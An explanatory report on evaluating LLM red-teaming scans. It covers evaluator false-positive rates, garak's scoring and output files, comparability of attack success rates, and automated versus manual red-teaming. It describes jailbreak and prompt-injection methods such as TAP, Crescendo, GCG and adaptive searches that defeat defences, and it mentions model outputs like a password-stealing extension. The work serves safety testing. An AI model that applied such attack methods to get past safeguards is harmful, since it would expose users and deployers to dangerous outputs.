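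**Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm.** Some scans count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If the evaluator has a false positive rate of 2.3% and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts at a request have about a 21% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At a rate of 37.9%, the chance is 99%. Errors on similar replies probably occur together, so the real chances may be lower, but the error rate for single replies clearly shouldn't be used as the error rate for requests.

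Adaptive attacks that stop at the first success have the same problem. A long search with TAP, for example, has many chances to stop at a reply that the evaluator wrongly scored as a success. A person should read the reply that ended the search before anyone reports the finding.

### A hand-labelling procedure for a small team

Labelling a sample of the team's own replies avoids most of these problems. Two people can do a useful first round in an afternoon. The procedure below is adapted from the one Timm and colleagues used for the Leaderboard.

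1. **Define success for each family of probes.** Timm and colleagues told their labellers to judge the substance of a reply. A reply that opens with an apology can still be a successful attack, and one that opens with "Sure" can contain nothing harmful. Harmful content that doesn't serve the attacker's goal doesn't count.
2. **Practise on the same ten replies.** Both people label them separately, compare their answers and rewrite any definition that caused a disagreement.
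3. **Draw two random samples from the log.** Take 100 replies that the evaluator flagged and 100 that it passed. Write down how many replies of each kind the whole scan produced.
4. **Hide the evaluator's labels and shuffle the replies.** Otherwise the labellers may drift towards the evaluator's verdict.
5. **Divide the replies, but have both people label 20% of them.** If they often disagree, the definitions need more work. Replies with no clear answer get a label of their own, so that the team can calculate the result with and without them.
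6. **Recheck the disagreements with the evaluator.** Mix in an equal number of replies on which human and evaluator agreed, so that the second look can find errors in both directions.

This comes to 240 labels, or about two hours per person at one minute each. Long or technical replies will take more time.

Suppose a scan produced 3,000 replies, of which the evaluator flagged 300, for an ASR of 10%. The labellers might find the following:

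| Evaluator's label | Replies in the scan | Replies labelled | Real successes in the sample | Estimated successes in the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 300 | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| Failure | 2,700 | 100 | 5 | 135 |

The estimated true ASR is (240 + 135) ÷ 3,000 = 12.5%. The team doesn't need the correction formula for this scan, but it can work out the error rates for later use. The evaluator caught 240 of 375 successes, a TPR of 64%, and wrongly flagged 60 of 2,625 failures, an FPR of 2.3%.

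Calculating the TPR directly from the 200 labelled replies would greatly overestimate it, because the sample includes a third of the flagged replies but less than 4% of the passed ones, where all the missed successes are. The evaluator flagged 80 of the sample's 85 real successes, which would give a TPR of 94%.

The estimate is also uncertain because the team labelled only 100 passed replies. Finding five missed successes among them is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 11%, which would put the ASR between 10% and 18% even if the count for the flagged replies were exact. Labelling another 200 passed replies would reduce the uncertainty more than labelling another 200 flagged ones. If the team found 15 successes among 300 passed replies, the range would narrow to 11% to 15%.

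A sample of 200 is too small to measure every family of probes separately. The team can decide where to look first by running a second evaluator over the saved replies and calculating D for each family, as Erez and colleagues did. Families with a high D should get extra labels. The others still need a few, since two evaluators can agree and both be wrong.

The labelled replies are worth keeping because, when a garak detector changes or the team switches to a new judge model, running the new version on the same replies gives a quick comparison with the old one. A new target or set of probes needs a fresh labelled sample, because the evaluator may make different mistakes on those replies.

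## What does the report say, and when can two scores be compared?

The numbers in a scan report depend on what the scanner counts as a success and what total it divides by, so two reports can give very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same model.

### garak's output files

According to garak's *Reporting*, garak writes three files for each run by default. The report file records every attempt and the totals for each probe-detector pair. The hit log lists only the successful attacks. An HTML page summarises the scores by probe family, then by probe and by detector. Garak also appends errors to a separate log that it keeps across runs.

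A wrapper that reads garak's report file can easily count attempts twice. As NVIDIA explains, garak records each attempt when the replies arrive and again after evaluating them, so a script should count only entries with status 2, which means evaluated. A high score can also be good or bad, depending on the metric. In garak's summary data, `absolute_score` is a pass rate but `hit_at_k` is a hit rate, so 0.9 is good for the first and bad for the second.

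A single reply can also appear in several results. garak's *Reading the results* describes a small 2023 scan of GPT-2 in which one profanity probe collected 20 replies and several keyword detectors checked them. One detector passed all 20, while another passed 17, a failure rate of 15%. Both results cover the same 20 replies, so adding them together would overstate the size of the scan.

Scanners differ in how they treat replies they can't score. garak counts them separately and leaves them out of the total, so a target that never gave a usable reply can show up as 0/0 instead of a perfect pass. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* describes pass rates that exclude attacks that ended in an error. Red Hat's risk assessment, by contrast, counts such errors as refusals.

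For a quick look behind the totals, garak has an analysis tool that gives ten positive and ten negative examples from failing probes.

### How garak turns pass rates into grades

A pass rate of 75% could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the probe is. garak therefore compares the target with a group of reference models, which garak's *Calibration* calls a "bag". The bag contains recent models of various sizes, with at most two from any one provider. garak's developers prefer open-weight models because they are the easiest to test. This preference also makes the bag suitable for comparison with other models from the Hub.

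For each combination of probe and detector, garak calculates a Z-score:

Z = (target's pass rate − reference models' average pass rate) ÷ standard deviation of the reference models' pass rates.

The standard deviation measures how much the reference models differ from each other. If they average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a target with a pass rate of 78% gets a Z-score of +1.2. garak rates anything over +1 as much better than average, but 22% of the attacks succeeded, so a good Z-score may only mean that the other models are also weak. On an easier probe, where the average is 96% and the standard deviation is 4 points, a target that passes 90% of the time gets −1.5, which is much worse than average.

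garak converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), which it calls DEFCON scores after the military alert levels. When it combines grades, it takes the lowest. Nine probes with a grade of 5 and one with a grade of 1 therefore give a combined grade of 1, so an average can't hide a serious failure. But adding a probe can only lower the combined grade or leave it unchanged, which puts large families of probes at a disadvantage beside small ones.

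garak can also calculate a single score for the whole run, from 1.0 to 5.0. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* gives the method. For each combination of probe and detector, garak takes the lower of the two grades. It then calculates the harmonic mean for tier 1 and for tier 2, and gives tier 1 twice the weight. The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and one low grade pulls it down sharply. Tier 1 grades of 5, 5 and 2 give

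3 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2) ≈ 3.33,

while their ordinary average is 4. If all the tier 2 grades are 4, the final score is (2 × 3.33 + 4) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.6.

Tier 3 doesn't count towards this score, so a team whose main risk is in tier 3 learns nothing about that risk from it. According to garak's documentation, relying on the score instead of the full results is a security risk "without exceptions".

Two scores are comparable only if the runs used the same version and configuration of garak. The program prints a checksum, and scores from runs with different checksums are not comparable. garak's developers expect that a model's score will probably fall as they release new versions. A team that sees a drop after an upgrade can rescan the old model with the new version to find out whether the model or the scanner changed.

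### What a wrapper adds

Wrappers often turn hits into "findings", which a security team can assign and track like ordinary software flaws. DefectDojo, a platform for managing such flaws, imports garak's hit log. According to its *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* page, DefectDojo merges all hits with the same probe, target and detector into one finding that records the number of hits. This makes a long log manageable, but the hit log leaves out replies that passed, so 30 hits in 50 replies would look the same as 30 hits in 5,000.

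The number of findings also depends on the wrapper. DefectDojo would show those thirty hits as one finding, whereas the platform that Dheekonda and colleagues describe lists each attack as a separate finding, with the prompt and the reply as evidence.

Wrappers usually also add a severity level. DefectDojo derives it from the detector's score and the family of probes. Dreadnode's platform combines the category of harm with a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied. A complete ransomware program and a job advert in gendered language both scored 1.0, but the platform rated the ransomware critical and the advert high. Neither method accounts for how a particular company uses the model, so a recruitment firm might well rank the advert higher.

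Risk-list tags help a compliance team find what it needs. NVIDIA shows that garak can group its report by a list such as OWASP's, and garak's *report (AVID)* describes a conversion to the AI Vulnerability Database format. But the tags can be too general to be very useful. Dheekonda and colleagues list tags for Llama 4 Scout that cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, manipulated input and the measurement of AI risk. These tags describe the method of attack, so they don't distinguish the ransomware from the job advert.

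Dreadnode's platform also shows trends and exports a PDF summary for executives. When reviewers correct a label, the platform recalculates all the totals. Corrections improve the results, but a trend can mislead if someone corrected one month's labels and not the next month's.

### How an ASR of 85% can include refusals

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85% for Llama 4 Scout, based on 674 attacks on 68 goals, with 7,727 tries in all. They classify 401 of the same 674 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals.

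The platform recorded 573 findings, and 573 ÷ 674 = 85.0%, so the ASR is almost certainly the share of attacks that produced a finding. The severity counts show what those findings were:

| Severity | Attacks | Outcome that the counts imply |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 232 | Jailbreak or partial success |
| High | 141 | Jailbreak or partial success |
| Medium | 48 | Jailbreak or partial success |
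| Low | 152 | Refusal |
| Not among the findings | 101 | Refusal |

The critical, high and medium findings add up to 421, exactly the number of jailbreaks and partial successes. The 152 low-severity findings are therefore probably refusals, and together with the 101 attacks that produced no finding they make up the 253. Dheekonda and colleagues don't break down the outcomes by severity, so this is an inference from the totals, but an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the inference is right, the 85% includes 152 refusals counted as successful attacks. Without them, the ASR is 421 ÷ 674 = 62.5%.

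The rates for the three attack methods, 96% for TAP and 100% for Crescendo and GAP, must use yet another definition. If they covered the same 674 attacks and counted success the same way, the overall rate would be between 96% and 100%. They may show the share of goals that each method achieved at least once. This is a guess, based on 65 of 68 goals being 95.6%.

Rates by transform are also hard to interpret. They range from 75% for Base64 to 100% for two transforms that give the model a persona. The agent ran only 674 attacks, too few to cover all 1,020 combinations of three attack methods, five transform options (including none) and 68 goals. If it used the persona transforms on easier goals, their 100% rates would partly reflect the choice of goals.

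The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and scored the replies, so the same errors may affect both. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that judges can overestimate severity, but their case study gives no error rate for Kimi K2 as a judge. Groq, an outside provider, hosted the target model, so the results apply to Groq's copy.

Llama 4 Scout still did badly. Without any transform, one attack produced a browser extension that steals passwords, and another produced a script for automated calls that would send voters to the wrong polling places. A team planning to use the model would have good reason to add protection whether the ASR was 60% or 85%. But if another model had an ASR of 70% counting only full jailbreaks, it would be wrong to call that model safer than Scout.

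### When two scores measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared. It treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates support for a party. The probability depends on who is attacking and how, which harmful requests are included, and what counts as a successful attack. Two ASRs are comparable if the underlying probabilities are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity).

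Comparisons of attack success rate (ASR) are often unfair because one attack gets more attempts per request than the other. Huang and colleagues (2023), for example, reported an ASR of 89% for their attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. Their attack collected 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising one, while GCG had only one reply per request.

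Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, with 49 replies for each prompt and setting. The success rate for single replies stayed around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature, as more prompts went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

As an extreme example, suppose that at a low temperature, two prompts out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. Then 20% of the prompts succeed whether the scan collects one reply to each or 49. If a higher temperature instead gives every prompt a 20% chance on each reply, single replies still succeed 20% of the time, but nearly every prompt will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

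Repeating an unmodified request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0 and collected 50 replies to each. According to their evaluator, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different evaluators, so the five-point gap means little. Anyone who reports a success rate over many tries should also report the rate for the unmodified request over the same number of tries. The Llama 4 Scout study has no such baseline.

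The requests can also make a comparison invalid. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but some were only for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. An ASR of more than 80% in that category is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety. Reading about twenty prompts from a scan is a quick way to catch this problem.

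Comparing categories within one scan is also risky. If a model has an ASR of 40% for malware and 10% for offensive language, the malware prompts may just be stronger attacks. garak's Z-scores help because they compare the model's result with other models' results on the same prompts.

### How one evaluator can favour a system

Using the same evaluator for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison, because its error rates may depend on how each system writes. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems succeed equally often and the evaluator is 80% accurate on both. The measured ASRs still differ by 14 points. The true and false positive rates in this table follow from the other figures in the example:

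| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the evaluator catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks that it flags by mistake | 16% | 30% |
| Evaluator's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

System A's measured ASR is 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 46%. System B's is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 60%.

The example shows a false gap between two equally weak systems, and the same error rates can also reverse a ranking. If system B's true ASR were only 40%, its measured ASR would be

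0.90 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 54%.

System B would then look worse than system A, although it was really 10 points better. The evaluator would rank system B ahead only if it were more than 23 points better.

Changing the evaluator has reversed the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) for one attack on Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based evaluator, the ASR was 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. These results alone don't show which evaluator was right. Andriushchenko and colleagues also noticed that their evaluators often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models.

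Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the evaluator's performance separately for each target and, where relevant, each attack method.

### How much a score can change by chance

Even with a perfect evaluator, a scan tests only some of the prompts that an attacker might use. Suppose it sends 100 different prompts, collects one reply to each and finds 20 hits. If the prompts are like a random sample of all prompts of that kind, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

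20% ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100) = 20% ± 7.8 points,

or roughly 12% to 28%. Now suppose a second model has 28 hits on another 100 prompts. The difference is 8 points, but its interval runs from about −4 to +20, so the second model may be no worse. With 1,000 prompts per model and the same percentages, the interval would be about 4 to 12 points, which is good evidence of a real difference. Sending both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually narrows the interval further.

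A scan with zero hits in 100 prompts is still compatible with a true ASR of up to about 3%. If the true ASR were 3%, the chance of 100 passes in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

garak reports confidence intervals when it has at least 30 results. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the observed results and calculates the ASR each time. A plain bootstrap fails when there are no hits, because every sample drawn from 100 passes also consists of passes, and the interval comes out as 0% to 0%. garak can also allow for a detector's errors if its developers have measured them, as garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes. Otherwise, the interval assumes a perfect detector.

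### Repeated tries and repeated replies

A low ASR for single replies offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 392 tries, the number that Huang and colleagues used, it is 98%.

This calculation applies to a single request that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try. A scan's ASR can also be 1% because one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, in which case repeating a request gains the attacker nothing. garak's per-prompt figure, hit@k, can distinguish these cases.

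Repeated replies to one prompt help measure how reliably that prompt works, but they reveal little about other prompts. Suppose a scan collects five replies to each of 100 prompts and finds 100 hits, an ASR of 20%. If the 500 replies were independent, the margin of error would be 3.5 points. But if every prompt either always succeeded or always failed, the four extra replies per prompt would add no information, and the margin would be 7.8 points, the same as with one reply per prompt.

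Real scans usually fall in between. In Larsen's experiment, for most prompts, all 20 replies got the same label, so the replies were far from independent. A simple solution is to calculate a success rate for each prompt and use the number of prompts, not replies, as the sample size. The documentation for Microsoft's testing tool Rampart similarly advises developers to leave out repeated trials when they want statistics about distinct prompts.

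The same problem affects the Llama 4 Scout results. With 674 independent attacks, an ASR of 85% would have a margin of error of 2.7 points. But the agent attacked each goal about ten times, and if one method achieves a goal, another often will too, so the attacks aren't independent. If we treat the 68 goals as the sample instead, the margin is about 8.5 points. That assumes the goals are typical of some larger set, but Dreadnode took them from its own collection.

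### What someone needs to repeat the scan

A saved configuration contains many of the necessary details. NVIDIA's example for its garak service specifies the probes, five replies per prompt and a threshold of 0.5 for the detector's score. It leaves the random seed empty, however, so a second run may produce different replies. To repeat a scan or compare its score with another, a reader needs to know:

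- the model's repository and commit hash, or the exact quantized file
- the program that ran the model and its version, or the provider's name and the date if someone else hosted it
- the chat template, system prompt and any filters or tools around the model
- the temperature, random seed, reply limit, stop characters and number of replies per prompt
- the scanner's version and full configuration, including any translation or other changes to the prompts
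- the name of each probe and the number of prompts it sent
- for adaptive probes, the goals, the attacker model, the maximum number of tries and the rule for stopping
- if an agent ran the scan, which model it used, its instructions, and any tests it dropped or changed along the way
- the evaluator's version, instructions and threshold, with its error rates on hand-labelled replies from this target
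- whether partial successes count, and whether the ASR is a share of replies, prompts, goals or attacks
- the number of errors and unscorable replies, and how the scanner counted them
- the hits and totals for each probe, with confidence intervals based on the number of distinct prompts
- any labels that a person changed after the scan
- the full log of prompts and replies, or a way for a qualified reviewer to see it if publishing it would be dangerous

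## What does automation find that manual red-teaming misses, and what does it miss?

Being able to repeat a scan exactly doesn't show whether people testing by hand would have found more failures, or different ones. The evidence suggests that automation is good at finding new ways to cause failures that someone has already defined, while people are better at noticing failures that nobody has defined yet. Few studies compare the two directly, and the headline figures of one large comparison seem to show more than the study measured.

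The usual arguments for automation are cost, speed and coverage. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) argues that manual testing is slow and expensive, and that people work inconsistently and overlook some attacks. NVIDIA's risk framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), presents some of the company's tools as a way to cover more test cases. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* says that garak tests for over 120 categories of weakness. If coverage means the number of known weaknesses tested, automation's advantage is hard to dispute, because a default garak run sends 29,000 requests, more than a person could practically type.

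### From weeks to hours

Dreadnode's main argument for automation is that it saves time. Dheekonda and colleagues say that operators spend weeks assembling attacks, transforms and scorers, and that their agent reduces this work to hours. Their evidence is an assessment of Llama 4 Scout that took about three hours from the first instruction to the sorted findings.

They acknowledge that it was quick partly because it used few attacks, transforms and types of harm. In their experience, a comprehensive assessment takes days. That would still save a lot of time, but "weeks to days" is a more accurate description.

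The "weeks" are also an estimate. Nobody gave the same 68 goals to an expert with PyRIT or garak and timed the work.

The agent made 7,727 tries in three hours, or about 43 a minute, which is faster than anyone could type. An ordinary script can send prompts just as fast, so the agent mostly saves the time it takes to write one. The three hours also exclude most of the time needed to read the results. About a quarter of the 573 findings were probably refusals, so someone has to read at least a sample, and checking them all at two minutes each would take 19 hours.

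A fair test would give the same target and goals to experts using scripts and experts using the agent. It would then count the hours of human work per confirmed finding, including set-up and review.

### What 69.5% against 47.6% measures

Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking applications built on language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. It reports success rates of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Dreadnode sells automated testing, so it had a commercial interest in this result.

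The rates count pairs of one person and one challenge. Someone who solves a challenge after 600 failures counts as one success, although only 1.97% of single attempts succeeded. The paper's results for each challenge add up to 6,627 pairs:

| Approach | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual work only | 6,280 | 47.6% |

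The 69.5% combines the first two rows, so more than half of the "automated" pairs also included manual work.

Mulla and colleagues inferred whether participants had used a script from their behaviour, without asking them. They grouped attempts into sessions, with gaps of no more than five minutes between attempts. A session counted as automated if it had over 1,000 requests or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. A classifier sorted many of the remaining sessions and passed likely cases of automation to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. The researchers labelled a session automated if either model judged it to be, and they acknowledge that this probably mislabelled some manual sessions.

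These rules favour automation in the comparison because the label partly depends on how long someone keeps trying. Someone who tries three prompts and leaves counts as a manual failure, while a long session is much more likely to count as automated.

The difference in persistence was enormous. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but 868 automated sessions of that length would need about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total. The averages fit the person-challenge pairs almost exactly:

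347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 ≈ 214,200.

On that reading, people who used automation made 59 times as many attempts at each challenge. They needed about 680 attempts per challenge solved, compared with 17 for people working by hand. Automation has the advantage of making repeated attempts easy, but these figures don't show how well the manual testers would have done if they had kept going.

Participants also chose their own method, so those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or determined. The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by its number of automated users gives about 48%, almost the same as the original figure, and automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges. A trial would need to assign people to methods at random to separate the effect of the method from differences between the people who chose it.

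The speed comparison has a similar problem. The median successful attack took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. Mulla and colleagues say manual work was 5.2 times faster, although these medians give a ratio of 7.7. They point out that hardly anyone writes a script for a challenge that takes a few minutes by hand, so the easy challenges make manual work look fast.

Each Crucible challenge also has a known answer. In many, the player has to extract a secret string, and the site confirms when an attack has worked. In one automated session, a program failed 613 times before it extracted the secret from a database. It could keep trying because it would detect success immediately. An open search has no secret string to find, so the tester has to decide whether a strange reply matters.

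AIRTBench, a Dreadnode benchmark from 2025, has the same limitation. It consists of 70 such challenges. Dheekonda and colleagues report that the best models solved up to 61% of them and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult tasks. Those models are more than a year old, so current ones would probably do better, but a higher score would still be little evidence of how well they perform in open searches.

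### People and programs against the same defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, come closer to a direct comparison. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with several automated methods, and held an online competition with over 500 participants. On selected scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and people succeeded 100%.

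The figures for "people" count a success by any participant, so they compare hundreds of people with a single search method. A company with two testers can't expect the same result, because individual results vary widely. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 217 active players, in which about 98% solved the first task but only about 34% solved the last. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved anything.

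The comparison by Nasr and colleagues is a year old. Its automated search used a language model to vary the prompts, so a better model might now close some of the gap with human red-teamers.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) gives an idea of what expert testing costs. The study tests a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. Seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours attacking models that use tools, at a cost of about $20,000. Of the 2,894 strategies they submitted, 386 worked against at least one model, with or without the defence. That is about $52 per successful strategy.

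Automated attackers worked on largely the same tasks as the people. To estimate the worst case, the study counts a task as broken if any attacker, human or automated, breaks it. This is a good way to measure how exposed a system is, because different attackers may break different tasks, but it doesn't show whether the people or the automated attackers did better.

In an older study, people who attacked defended models over several turns succeeded much more often than automated attacks did. Against three defences, people succeeded 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of the time, while a combination of automated attacks succeeded 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3% of the time. These figures are second-hand, from a review reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), and may no longer hold. For example, Dheekonda and colleagues found that automated conversations worked very well on Llama 4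 Scout, but they had no human testers for comparison.

### What Microsoft's testers found by hand

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team, the group behind PyRIT. The team adopted automation because it had too many products to test by hand. It also uses automation to repeat a test often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. But the paper argues that automation should not take people out of the process. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, first author of the Dreadnode paper, also co-wrote the Microsoft paper, so the two positions are probably closer than their main claims suggest.

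Their first argument is that a scan of the bare model doesn't account for how the model will be used. The same model can help someone write stories or summarise patient records, and it gets the same score in both cases, even though a mistake in a patient summary is much more dangerous.

Some replies also need a specialist to judge them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models can recognise hate speech or sexual content fairly well, but they are less reliable judges in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. In several operations, Bullwinkel's team asked specialists to assess replies that neither its own members nor a language model could evaluate.

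The evidence on culture is more mixed. The team tested Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Refusals worked surprisingly well in all four, even though Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. This is encouraging for automated tests that translate their prompts. However, what counts as harmful varies with politics and culture, and translating a prompt doesn't change the definition of harm it tests.

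Other failures occur without an attacker. A scanner that looks for successful attacks could easily pass a reply that a grieving person would find cruel. The team held conversations in which the user had lost a relative, wanted mental health advice or talked about self-harm. Judging the replies took emotional intelligence, and the team is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for such tests.

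People can also examine the rest of the system around the model. In one application that processed videos, the team found an outdated version of the video software FFmpeg, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources by uploading a malicious video. garak would have missed this flaw because it didn't involve the model's replies. An ordinary scanner for outdated software might well have found it, though, so the example is better evidence of the limits of prompt-based scanning than of automation in general.

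The strongest argument for manual red-teaming is that people can look for harms nobody has listed yet. When models became more persuasive, the team wondered whether criminals could use one to run scams. It connected a model to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, creating a system that could talk to victims without a human caller. Existing benchmarks help little with such questions because they measure harms that people have already described. The team also turns newly identified harms into probes, so later tests can be automated.

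These examples come from the team's own account, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report what an automated scan of the same products would have found. So the examples show that people can find such failures, but not that automation would always miss them. Manual work can also be hard on testers, who may see a lot of disturbing material and need to be able to stop.

Some of the team's work was neither fully manual nor fully automated. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify gender, such as one about a secretary and a boss. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. The repetition showed whether a stereotype appeared consistently or by chance.

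### New attacks and new harms

AI companies' written safety policies also largely leave out harms that nobody has listed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies, including NVIDIA, against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The policies mostly dealt with predefined categories such as cyberattacks and weapons.

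NVIDIA's framework is a partial exception. Simkin and colleagues promise to stress-test models against extreme but plausible scenarios, which could reveal new risks. But the hazards they list for frontier models are familiar: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. garak doesn't test for unknown kinds of weakness, because someone has to describe a weakness before writing a probe for it.

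The assessment covers written commitments, which may differ from what a company does. NVIDIA says that human red-teaming is critical to its model release decisions, and that two skilled teams look for problems not caught elsewhere. It lists "manual" as a defining feature of red-teaming, based on interviews with dozens of practitioners. For example, a tester may sense that a model is about to refuse and change the subject before returning to the request. In this view, automation is useful mainly for giving people leads. Chouldechova and colleagues also consider manual work critical for finding new kinds of attack, and point out that automation makes red-teaming look more like benchmarking.

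A modern scanner can do more than run a fixed catalogue of attacks. NVIDIA describes garak as combining static, dynamic and adaptive probes, and adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rely on prompting, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a third defence, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

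This is good evidence that automation can do more than repeat old attacks. It doesn't show that automation can find new harms, because the search always had a goal and a way to score progress. A search for ways to make an assistant send money to a stranger may find a route that no person has thought of, but it won't reveal that the assistant is rude to people with poor spelling unless the score also measures rudeness.

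An agent can also propose goals, as Giskard's commercial service does, but none of these comparisons tests whether an agent's goals would cover harms that people had missed.

The person who writes an agent's instructions also influences what it finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence asking for bad behaviour to detailed lists of harms with definitions.

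The researchers then tested how much such differences matter. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the levels ran from the general category to loss of life to one specific poison. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them with PAIR. The researchers used the prompts on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker, refinement method and judge stayed the same.

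Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Instructions that included examples of harm had higher success rates, and those that explicitly defined harm had lower ones. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because these features came from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

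They conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, and that results mean little without those instructions. As an easy precaution, a team with an agent can have two people write instructions independently and give each version half of the budget. Findings that appear under only one version show how much the wording matters.

### Which approach suits which task

| Task | Better supported | Evidence and its limits |
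|---|---|---|
| Checking for regressions after fine-tuning | Automation | A scanner can send the same prompts with the same settings each time. This follows from how scanners work, not from a comparative trial. |
| Comparing many models | Automation | Manual testing became impractical for Microsoft's team as products multiplied. The comparison still depends on the evaluator's errors for each model. |
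| Finding new harms | People | Bullwinkel and colleagues give convincing cases, but without an automated control. |
| Testing specialist content | People as judges, automation to produce variations | Microsoft's team found language-model judges less reliable in specialist fields. |
| Attacking through long conversations | Unsettled | People had a large lead in an older study. Automated conversations now work well on at least one model, but without a human comparison. |
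| Attacking models that use tools | Both together | In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, which included such models, a crowd beat a search. *Render Before Reading* combines both to estimate the worst case. |

The first two rows list good reasons to buy or build a scanner. A team that deploys one application and rarely changes it has less need for one, and may learn more from a few days with a specialist.

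### How a person's finding becomes a probe

NVIDIA stores attacks that people have found, using garak to run them against other models. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has also described red-teaming as a step towards automated measurement. A smaller team can likewise have people look for new attacks and use automated scans to repeat them on other models.

Suppose a pharmacy chain fine-tunes a model from the Hub to answer customers' questions and releases a new version every two weeks. Before one release, a pharmacist and a software tester spend a day talking to it. The pharmacist plays a parent who mentions a child's age, then asks about a dose several messages later. The assistant recommends the adult dose and adds a standard warning. None of garak's probe families tests for this mistake, since the question isn't an attack and the model has no reason to refuse it.

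1. The tester repeats the conversation 20 times. The assistant gives the adult dose in 6 of them, so the problem is not a one-off.
2. The pharmacist writes down what counts as a failure and decides the borderline cases, such as a correct dose for a child of a different age.
3. A language model drafts 200 variations with other medicines, ages and wordings. The pharmacist keeps 40 that a real customer might write.
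4. The tester writes a detector that compares the recommended dose with the pharmacy's own table. The pharmacist labels 100 replies by hand to measure the detector's errors.
5. The new probe joins the fixed core of tests. With five replies to each of the 40 conversations, it produces 200 replies per release.
6. An adaptive agent receives the definition as a goal and looks for other conversations that lead to a wrong dose. The pharmacist reads its hits, and the tester saves the confirmed ones for later releases.

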